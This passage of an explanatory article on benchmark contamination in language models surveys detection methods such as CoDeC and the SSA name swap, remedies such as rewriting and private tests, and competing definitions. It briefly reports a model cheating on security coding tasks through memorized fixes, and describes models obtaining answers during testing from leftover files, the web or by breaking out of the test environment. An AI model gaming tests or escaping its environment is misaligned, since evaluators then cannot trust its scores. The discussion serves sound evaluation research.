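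Most of these advantages come from the test sheet, not the factor. The four scores for Qwen2.5-14B on GSM8K are more informative than the 0.49 that replaces them, because they show that the model was very familiar with the topic, had little information about the benchmark itself and recognized some of its content. An evaluator could publish those scores and the answers beside the raw accuracy, without adjusting it.

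A credible correction would require calibrating the scores. Researchers could inject known amounts of test material into the training data of a range of models, measure how far each score rises above the model's performance on items that weren't injected, and fit the rules to those differences. They would then need to test the rules on models and benchmarks not used in the fitting. Xu and colleagues avoided tuning because ordinary evaluators can't run such experiments, but one group could do the calibration and publish the settings for others to use. The semantic questions would also need a comparison group, such as models trained on general text about the topic but never on the benchmark, so that a model wouldn't be penalized for knowing who Trump is.

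## Which checks and remedies work at which level?

An evaluator who can search the training corpus can look for leaks at all four levels. Most evaluators can't, so they must infer exposure from the probabilities a model gives to text or, if the developer withholds those too, from its answers alone. The table shows which levels each main kind of check covers.

| Check | What the evaluator needs | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
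|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String search | Corpus | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Embedding search, with a language model as judge | Corpus | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Probability of a single item | Token probabilities | No | No | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Recall questions, such as the *DCR* test sheet | Answers | Unreliable | Partly | Partly | Partly |
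| SSA name swap | Answers | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly | Yes |

A string search can separate data contamination (L3) from label contamination (L4) if it also covers the answers. It can find pages that name a benchmark, but Spiesberger and colleagues found that it missed nearly all semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data.

Some benchmark creators add a canary string, a unique code that marks pages for developers to filter out of training data. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the string from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, so some pages containing it must have been in their training data. Those pages may not have included any test items, because the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation.

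### Token probabilities and CoDeC

Training on a text raises the probability a model assigns to it, so many checks treat a high probability as a sign that the model has seen the text. Fu and colleagues found that such checks can do no better than guessing on individual texts from a model's pre-training data. Models also assign high probability to simple text, whether or not they trained on it.

Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), which Zawalski and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, compares the model with itself and judges a whole dataset at once:

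1. Measure how probable the model finds one item, averaged over its tokens.
2. Put another item from the same dataset in front of it and measure again.
3. Record whether the probability fell.
4. Repeat for the other items. The score is the percentage whose probability fell.

An extra example from a dataset usually helps a model predict other items if it hasn't trained on that dataset, because the example shows what the items look like. If the model has trained on the dataset, the example adds little and can disrupt the recall of memorized text. For instance, Pythia 1.4B had not trained on GSM8K, and adding a GSM8K question about ticket prices made most of the tokens in another question, about a school class, more probable. Pythia had trained on a collection of physics abstracts, and adding one of these abstracts made nearly every token of another less probable.

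The researchers tested 13 models with public training data, using datasets that were in that data and datasets published later. CoDeC ranked a random dataset from the training data above a random later one 99.9 percent of the time. Three checks based on probability alone did so 75.7 to 89.6 percent of the time.

Nearly all the seen datasets scored above 80 percent, and nearly all the unseen ones scored below 60. Zawalski and colleagues consider scores in between ambiguous because they could come from a partial leak or from related training data. Among the unseen datasets, Amazon reviews, news articles and a book of colonial memoirs scored highest, at up to about 60 percent, and the models had trained on a lot of similar text. A very diverse dataset can also reach 60 percent without any leak, because a model can learn little about one item from another. The researchers therefore recommend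 comparing several models on the same dataset and looking for outliers.

Finding a leaked benchmark is probably harder than this test suggests. The seen datasets were large parts of the training corpus, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, whereas a benchmark might contribute a few hundred questions to a corpus of trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning a model on a dataset raised its score above 90 percent, but fine-tuning also exposes the model to the dataset in a concentrated form.

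CoDeC also can't identify the level of a leak. Training on cropped or altered MMLU questions raised the score for the originals, so the method can catch some semantic-level exposure that a string search would miss. But unseen MMLU questions also scored high, so a score of 90 percent could mean that a model trained on the test questions, on rewordings of them or on other questions of the same kind. Zawalski and colleagues advise measuring only text that is certain to have appeared in training, such as the question without its answer, but a score measured that way can't distinguish L3 from L4.

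Low CoDeC scores are hard to interpret in large models. Llama-Nemotron-Ultra, with 253 billion parameters, scored below 20 percent on every benchmark, while a related model with 4 billion scored high on several. Zawalski and colleagues think larger models rely less on memorization. In the injection experiments, however, a few leaked copies helped large models more than small ones, so CoDeC may be less sensitive in large models. The tests with known training data only covered models up to 56 billion parameters.

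The method failed completely on GPT-OSS 20B, which scored above 99 percent on every dataset because its tuning for chat and reasoning leads it to break off ordinary text and start a dialogue. Other models tuned heavily in this way could have the same problem.

### The SSA test

Recall questions detect a leak only if the model can still produce what it learned. The SSA test avoids this by comparing the model's answers before and after a name swap, such as "Wannetta" for Trump. Xu and colleagues combine the results in one number:

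SSA Factor = (accuracy on original items − accuracy on altered items) × share of answers that changed × 100

After training on LIAR2's test answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.73 percent on the original statements and 30.62 percent on the altered ones, and 59.45 percent of its answers changed. Multiplying the drop in score by the share of changed answers gives a factor of 0.1511 × 0.5945 × 100, or 8.98. The factor stays low when only one of the two quantities is high.

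The table gives this model's results after each injection, with all columns except the last in percent.

| Injected level | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | Answers changed | SSA Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 22.9 | 47.0 | 0.73 |
| L1 | 26.5 | 23.4 | 31.9 | 0.97 |
| L2 | 29.8 | 27.1 | 58.9 | 1.61 |
| L3 | 32.2 | 27.7 | 45.5 | 2.06 |
| L4 | 45.7 | 30.6 | 59.5 | 8.98 |

Xu and colleagues tested the nine models from *DCR* in their original form and after each of the four injections, making 45 variants. The average factor was 0.8 for the original models, about 1.3 at L1, 1.8 at L2, 2.7 at L3 and 7.9 at L4. In the five models with at least 3 billion parameters, the correlation between accuracy and the factor was 0.97 or higher. In the four smaller models, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.81 and was not statistically significant.

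These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each uses only five data points, and the formula for the factor includes accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the altered statements stayed between 23 and 31 percent, so a large rise on the original statements would increase the factor almost automatically.

The factor also has no fixed threshold for contamination. Qwen2.5-32B had a factor of 2.40 before any injection, higher than the 2.25 that Qwen2.5-1.5B reached after training on the test answers. Xu and colleagues could compare each model before and after injection, but an outside evaluator usually has only one version.

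### What a changed answer means

The original Qwen2.5-7B changed 47 percent of its answers when the names changed. Some of these changes were probably noise, since a model that is right 24 percent of the time on a six-way task must have low confidence in many of its answers.

Others may have been reasonable. One LIAR2 statement claims that Donald Trump wrote in a book that being an atheist gives him an edge in every deal. The altered version replaces Trump with Rylan Thorne, described in a note as a businessman and politician. Information about Trump's books and public remarks on religion gives a model grounds to doubt the original claim. The model has no such information about Thorne, so it should be less confident. A human fact-checker would also use what is known about the speaker.

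Xu and colleagues argue that the truth of a claim shouldn't depend only on whom it is about. That is a good objection to a model that answers "false" whenever a certain politician's name comes up. But a short statement from LIAR2 contains little evidence, so any model must rely mostly on background knowledge. The test can't distinguish that knowledge from prejudice or a memorized answer.

The test is fairer if the prompt includes the evidence, with the names changed there too. *LiveFact* describes a fake-news benchmark that works this way. Every month its developers collect news events, use a language model to write real, fake and ambiguous claims about them, and have people check the results. The November 2025 edition has 4,392 claims about 737 events.

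To test the SSA Factor, its developers fine-tuned three models on data that was 30 percent test claims with their answers.

| Model | Answers changed, clean | Answers changed, contaminated | SSA Factor, clean | SSA Factor, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.5% | 34.0% | 0.08 | 5.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.8% | 45.7% | 0.18 | 6.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.3% | 39.2% | 0.08 | 5.30 |

The clean models rarely changed their answers, so the jump after contamination is a much clearer signal than anything in the LIAR2 results. The clean Qwen3-30B lost 4.9 points although only 1.5 percent of its answers changed, which is impossible if the points measure accuracy. Even if 4.9 percent had changed, its factor would be only 0.24.

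The experiment tested only very heavy label-level contamination, so it doesn't show that the factor would detect a milder leak. As a remedy, the name swap removed about two-thirds of the contaminated Qwen3-30B's gain, lowering its score from 99.89 to 84.77 percent. The clean version scored 77.00 percent with the latest evidence in the prompt.

### Removing leaked items from the score

An evaluator can also discard the test items that seem to have leaked and score the model on the rest, but unreliable detectors leave an unknown number of leaked items in the test. *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several detectors to keep the false discovery rate, the proportion of leaked items among those kept as clean, below a limit the evaluator chooses.

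Suppose a model answers every leaked item and 60 percent of the clean items correctly. If 10 percent of the items left after filtering are leaked, the model scores 64 percent on the filtered set, only 4 points too high.

The guarantee limits the leaked items that remain, but it doesn't limit the clean items that the filter discards. With weak detectors, a filter might have to discard much of the benchmark to stay within the limit, although Zhang and colleagues report that their filter keeps its statistical power. The remaining items could also be harder or easier than the full set. The filter looks for test items that the model trained on, so it could correctly keep an item as unseen even if training on a semantic duplicate helped the model answer it.

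### Rewriting the benchmark

Writing a new benchmark is expensive. The 448 questions of GPQA, a science benchmark, cost over $120,000. Many researchers have therefore proposed ways to rewrite existing questions automatically. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of these strategies on ten models and five benchmarks.

They judged each strategy by two measures. Fidelity is the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewrite. Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which a model gets the same result before and after it trains on the original benchmark.

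Comparing only overall accuracy would hide some failures. If a model gets only questions 1 and 2 right in the original version of a five-question test, and only questions 4 and 5 right in the new version, it scores 40 percent both times. But the results match only on question 3, which the model gets wrong both times, so fidelity is 20 percent.

The table shows results for MMLU after heavy contamination, in which the models trained on the benchmark alone for three passes.

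| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85.2% |
| Some words replaced with synonyms | 93.5% | 85.9% |
| Translation into Chinese | 76.1% | 85.5% |
| Six combined changes, including added context and extra wrong options | 68.6% | 88.9% |
| New questions in a similar style | 69.6% | 89.3% |
| New questions about related facts and basic ideas | 65.5% | 96.5% |

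Sixteen of the strategies aim to preserve a question's meaning, but none improved resistance significantly on every benchmark. The four that change the meaning improved resistance on the two benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tested them, but fidelity fell to between 66 and 77 percent.

Some rewrites changed the meaning of the questions. The six combined changes turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong. Another strategy replaced a simple question about the products of a chemical reaction with one comparing the reaction to others of its type.

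However, low fidelity doesn't always mean a rewrite is bad. Models often answer a faithful paraphrase differently, as Faghih and colleagues found with GSM8K. A new test of the same skill would also have low fidelity. If a model got 60 percent right on each test and the results were independent, fidelity would be 52 percent, yet both tests could measure average ability equally well. Requiring a match on every question is reasonable for an updated MMLU but too strict for a new test meant to replace it.

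RepliQA, a benchmark about fictional people and events, may also be an exception to this conclusion. Translation into Chinese raised resistance under heavy contamination from 59.7 to 95.9 percent, while fidelity stayed at 96.2 percent. Every strategy had at least 95 percent fidelity there, perhaps because uncontaminated models got most of the questions wrong in any version.

Sun and colleagues used three detection methods to confirm that their models were uncontaminated at the start. One was a type of probability check that Fu and colleagues found unreliable, so some of the models may already have trained on older benchmarks such as MMLU. RepliQA's release date, December 2024, is better evidence that the models had not seen that benchmark.

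The taxonomy helps to explain why rewriting benchmark questions achieves so little. If the original question leaked with its answer, a faithful rewrite can prevent exact recall, but it turns a label-level leak into a semantic-level one, because the model has still trained on the same problem in other words. Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned models gained heavily from this kind of overlap.

### Fresh and private tests

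Testing a model on questions written after its training data ends rules out data-level and label-level exposure in pre-training. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7 percent on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, up from 69.3 percent for its predecessor. The article rules out contamination because the exam took place after the training cutoff. That is right for the exam questions, but the model could still have trained on older olympiad problems with similar solutions.

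OpenAI takes the same approach in some of its own tests. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI built ExploitBench, which measures how well models exploit software flaws, from recent vulnerabilities that were unlikely to have been in models' training data. A revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also clarified which alignment tests the company had built after training the model.

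The protection doesn't last. *LiveFact*'s claims from November 2025 were new to models trained before then, but a model trained in 2026 may have both the claims and reports of the events in its training data. Monthly updates solve this but make scores less comparable, since one month's claims may be harder than another's. Old editions also become practice material for new ones, so contamination at the information level is still possible.

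A private test set can stay in use for longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a correction about ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Anthropic had said that it trained the model only on the public training set, but it had also trained the model on the public test set. It replaced a chart of public test scores with results from a semi-private set that it had not used in training. These results were usable despite the leak because a private set protects the test items and their answers. It does not prevent practice on similar items, however, so the results did not come from a model new to this type of puzzle.

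### Control tests and developers' audits

A control benchmark can reveal whether a high score depends on leaked items. *Section 6* of an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes such a check for CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. The model scored 83.2 percent on the original questions and 85.1 percent on newly written variants. These scores are good evidence against large gains from memorized answers, if the variants aren't easier.

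A close control like this one can miss semantic-level gains. In the MuSR experiment, accuracy rose about equally on seen and unseen mysteries, so comparing the two halves would not have revealed the contamination. A control with a different format could reveal the gain, but the scores might then differ only because one test is harder.

Sometimes no good control exists. Anthropic found that its training data contained a large share of the images from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with pictures. The images had come from textbooks and homework sites. Anthropic could not easily make variants of equal difficulty, so it left the results out of the system card. According to a companion page of the summary, Anthropic filters its training corpus for benchmark material, including images, but regards some leakage as inevitable.

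For SWE-bench, Anthropic checks the answers instead. *SWE-bench*, another page of the summary, explains that a Claude model compares each fix with the human-written one and estimates the probability that the fix came from memory. It counts copied code and distinctive comments as evidence, but not similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Mythos Preview kept its lead over earlier models however strictly Anthropic filtered out suspicious fixes. This check works best for label-level recall and could easily miss recall of a single crucial detail, as when GPT-5.2 recalled the "edit_only" parameter.

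Outside evaluators can run similar audits. Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks and confirmed cheating on 38 of them. Almost all of these cases involved fixes the model had memorized in training. The company says no instruction in the prompt can prevent this.

Filtering the training data would help more, but the filters developers describe are often meant for other problems. In its August 2026 updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes filtering training data to maintain quality, reduce personal information and limit harmful content. A well-written math problem with a correct solution would pass all three filters, even if it came from a benchmark.

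## Where does contamination end and legitimate learning begin?

A developer who wants to keep a benchmark out of the training data has to decide which texts to remove. Researchers agree on removing test questions with their answers, but they disagree about background reading on the topic, facts about the benchmark, practice on similar tasks and even test questions without answers.

### A broad and a narrow definition

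On the broad view, exposure at any of the four levels can contaminate a model. Xu and colleagues' 2024 survey acknowledged that some studies treat contamination as harmless or even useful, but it still counted background material and facts about the benchmark as contamination because both can bias a model's answers.

Palavalli and colleagues drew a narrower line in another 2024 taxonomy. By their definition, training data contaminates a model only if it gives a signal about the correct label of at least one test item. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, list three things that Palavalli and colleagues consider legitimate even though they can raise scores:

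- language understanding, such as learning Arabic before a test in Arabic
- prior understanding of the task, such as practice in classifying other film reviews
- transductive learning, which means learning from the test inputs without their labels

The table applies both definitions to the same examples.

| What the model trains on | Broad view (four levels) | Narrow view |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic text unrelated to the test items | Not contamination | Not contamination |
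| SST-2's training sentences, with labels | Information level | Not contamination |
| SST-2's test sentences, without labels | Data level | Not contamination |
| The share of neutral labels in ArSen | Information level | Unclear |
| "Kamala Harris lost the 2024 US election" | Semantic level | Unclear |
| A reworded GSM8K test question, with its answer | Semantic level | Contamination |
| A GSM8K test question, with its answer | Label level | Contamination |

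The two views differ most on test inputs without labels. Xu and colleagues rank exposure to these inputs as the second most severe, while Palavalli and colleagues don't count it as contamination.

Transductive learning is an established technique for jobs where the inputs are available in advance. If an archive wants to sort 10,000 letters by subject, a model can reasonably study all of them first, because it won't have to sort any others. A benchmark is different because its test items stand in for future ones. A model that has studied the test items might handle them better than new ones, and its score would then be too high.

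For some tasks, this distortion seems to be small. When Kocyigit and colleagues leaked only the source texts of a translation benchmark, scores on the leaked edition rose barely more than scores on an unleaked edition. That supports the narrow view for translation. Fact-checking is a harder case, because a news article that repeats a LIAR2 statement as fact also hints at the label. The narrow definition could still cover that article, since the hint is a signal.

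The word "signal" is also the definition's weak point. The sentence about Harris is good evidence that Trump became the 47th president, so it gives a signal about that test item's label. But a textbook also gives a signal about exam answers. If such evidence counts, the narrow definition is almost as broad as the semantic level. Palavalli and colleagues probably mean signals that come from the test set itself. This would exclude the Harris sentence, but it might include ArSen's label frequencies, which make "neutral" a better guess for every item.

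Another way to narrow the definition is to count overlap as contamination only if it improves performance, as Dekoninck and colleagues do, according to Cheng and colleagues. By this rule, COPA and SIQA would be clean for the models that Singh and colleagues tested, despite heavy overlap. Much of the overlap in older commercial models might not count either. Ravaut and colleagues report that the developers of GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4 all found mostly small differences between scores on clean and overlapping items.

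A definition based on effect is useful for interpreting a finished score, but less useful to a developer filtering a corpus, who has to choose what to remove before anyone can measure the effect.

### Practice for the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) take a third position in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They use "training on the test task" for any practice that brings knowledge of the evaluation tasks into training. Some developers add instructions and worked responses to the pre-training corpus, or rewrite part of it as questions and answers. Others choose the mix of training data that gives the best benchmark results. These practices can improve a model's benchmark results even if it never sees a test item.

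Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this cheating, but they argue that it makes comparisons between models unreliable. They tested 56 models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted this equation:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computing power used in pre-training, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy expected from random guessing. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computing power. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

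The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training splits for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. Afterward, the newer models' remaining advantage was small and not statistically significant. The older models had improved much more, which suggests that the newer ones had already had plenty of similar practice.

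A second experiment makes it unlikely that memorized test questions explain the MMLU gap. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are multiple-choice benchmarks, but evaluators usually score them by checking which answer text the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it the list of options. Tested this way, newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU, newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU. Their lead on MMLU also disappeared when the options were not listed, which suggests that they were better at answering multiple-choice questions rather than more knowledgeable.

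This is much stronger evidence that familiarity with a format can change scores than the experiments on leaked facts about a benchmark provide. But this kind of practice doesn't clearly fit any of the four levels. The practice questions came from other benchmarks, so they were neither facts about MMLU nor part of its training split. They would meet the semantic condition only if some resembled MMLU items closely enough.

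Equal practice also changed the rankings on GSM8K, where models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56 and one moved by 21. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's own training data. They compared the rankings from each pair of benchmarks with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than chance. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after fine-tuning, which means the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order typically rose from about 76 percent to about 88 percent.

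The remedy gives models material that the broad view counts as contamination. Zhang and colleagues used training splits, which the 2025 version of the four-level taxonomy places at the information level. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version for benchmarks without training data, in which models practice by reinforcement learning at test time. It reports that this also brought rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another math benchmark, closer together. Practice on test questions without their answers would be a data-level leak if it happened in pre-training. These methods are fair because every model gets the same exposure and the evaluator discloses it.

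Equal practice, however, shows what a model can achieve after more training, while most people use a model as released. If one developer has taught a model to solve word problems and another hasn't, the difference matters to users, and the adjustment may hide it. Zhang and colleagues accept that testing models as they are remains useful for judging whether they are ready to deploy.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 meters above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes adopted it. The comparison works well for rankings, but a race among equally prepared runners can't show how fast each would have run without that preparation.

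### The purpose of the score

The dispute is hard to settle in general because the same training text can be legitimate for one test and a leak for another. According to Angulo and colleagues, earlier access to information becomes contamination when it lets a system reach a score by means other than the ability the score is meant to measure.

They give examples from clinical genetics. Suppose a test item asks which gene causes a rare disease, and the model has read the paper that identified the gene. If the test measures knowledge of the medical literature, the model acquired that knowledge by reading the paper, and there is nothing to correct. If the test measures whether a model can work out the cause from a patient's symptoms and genetic data, the model can recall the answer from the paper instead. If the test measures whether a model could have predicted the discovery from earlier evidence,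 a correct answer from a model that has read the paper is no evidence that it could have.

Reading about COVID gives a model knowledge that a medical test is meant to measure, but it could also bias the model's answers in a sentiment test. Xu and colleagues count this reading as semantic contamination in both cases, so an evaluator can't tell from the level alone whether the score is misleading.

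Knowledge tests can still be contaminated, because they sample a much larger subject. For example, a subject might have 100,000 facts, of which an exam covers 1,000. A model knows 90 percent of the tested facts but only 60 percent of the others, because its corpus contained extra pages about the exam's topics. It scores 90 percent while knowing 60.3 percent of the subject. The model's knowledge of the tested facts is real, but the exam no longer represents the rest of the subject.

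For reasoning tests, the problem is familiarity with the type of question. GSM8K fairly tests whether a model can solve ordinary school math problems, even if the model has practiced on thousands of them, as students do. But a high score is poor evidence that the model can reason through unfamiliar problems. Gains like those on the unseen MuSR mysteries are therefore real improvements at one kind of puzzle, and they mislead only when someone presents them as gains in general reasoning.

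Angulo and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a model relied on a familiar pattern. Before scoring the model, the evaluator chooses changes that shouldn't affect the ability being tested, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant extra clause. The evaluator then reports the scores on the original and altered questions together. A gap larger than chance would explain is evidence that the model relied on the pattern, though not proof. The check has no universal threshold, because the acceptable changes depend on what the test measures.

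### Useful models and wide coverage

Spiesberger and colleagues raise an objection to their own work. A model may not need to handle unfamiliar problems to be useful if its developers can make every common task familiar. Language models are already useful, so it may not matter if much of their ability comes from training on similar tasks.

Some developers pursue this kind of coverage deliberately. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method for choosing pre-training documents that resemble benchmark examples. Comparing every document with every example would take too much computing power, so the researchers train a small classifier to predict which documents would rank in the top 10 percent. They keep the highest-scoring tenth of the corpus, measured in tokens. On a strict reading of the semantic condition, this method adds contamination,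 although its purpose is to improve models.

Spiesberger and colleagues accept that the objection is valid and give two replies. First, developers who take this approach should say so openly, because benchmark scores traditionally assume that training and test data are strictly separate. Second, even perfect performance on cases that lie between familiar ones may not mean a model can handle truly new ones.

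The first reply is stronger because it requires only that the score be described accurately. The second depends on how far such models generalize, which is an open question. How much that question matters depends on the benchmark. One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, which programmers do need to do, so a model that has seen many solutions is more useful for that task. Few people need a model to solve murder mysteries in the style of MuSR. That benchmark is valuable only as a sign of broader reasoning, so practice that helps only with its mysteries makes the score less informative without making the model more useful.

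Wide coverage is also hard for outsiders to verify. A developer may have covered the tasks in popular benchmarks much better than the tasks users bring. A high benchmark score would then overstate the model's usefulness, even for someone who doesn't care whether it can reason about new problems.

### Other ways to classify contamination

The four levels describe what leaked. Other classifications record when it leaked, how much leaked or which remedy would have prevented it.

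| What the classification sorts by | Categories | What it adds to the four levels |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Pre-training, fine-tuning, after deployment | Exposure through later use, such as test questions in user conversations that a developer trains on |
| Scale | Single items, whole datasets | The difference between one leaked question and a leaked test set |
| Part of the item | Text, label, or both | Answers that leak without their questions |
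| Remedy | Direct, derivative, temporal, distributional, acquired | Events that became known after someone wrote the question, and answers found during the test |

Cheng and colleagues cover the first three in their survey. For models that process images, they also mention a distinction between leaks within one type of data and leaks across types. This distinction is useful for a benchmark like MMMU-Pro, where a picture can leak without the question about it.

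Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by remedy. Their "acquired" type covers answers that a model finds during testing, whether in files left in the test environment, on the web or by breaking out of the environment. Because this contamination happens during a particular test run, a benchmark's creators can't guarantee in advance that it won't happen.

Angulo and colleagues also tested whether other people could apply their scheme. Two outside coders read system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports and recorded what each document disclosed about the five types and three related matters. Agreement on these eight variables ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the lowest values arose because nearly every document disclosed nothing, which leaves little room to agree beyond chance. For the acquired type, however, the coders often disagreed about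 whether the category applied. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test of the four levels, but the overlap between them would probably cause similar disagreements.

Only the group that created the four-level scheme seems to have used it to classify or measure contamination. Xu and colleagues used it in *DCR* and again in *SSA*, and the same research group applied label-level contamination in *LiveFact*. Angulo and colleagues cite the scheme but build their own. Spiesberger and colleagues cite the group's 2025 work as earlier research on semantic duplicates but use their own definition of a duplicate. Ravaut and colleagues' survey, which covers research up to early 2025, keeps the older two-way split.
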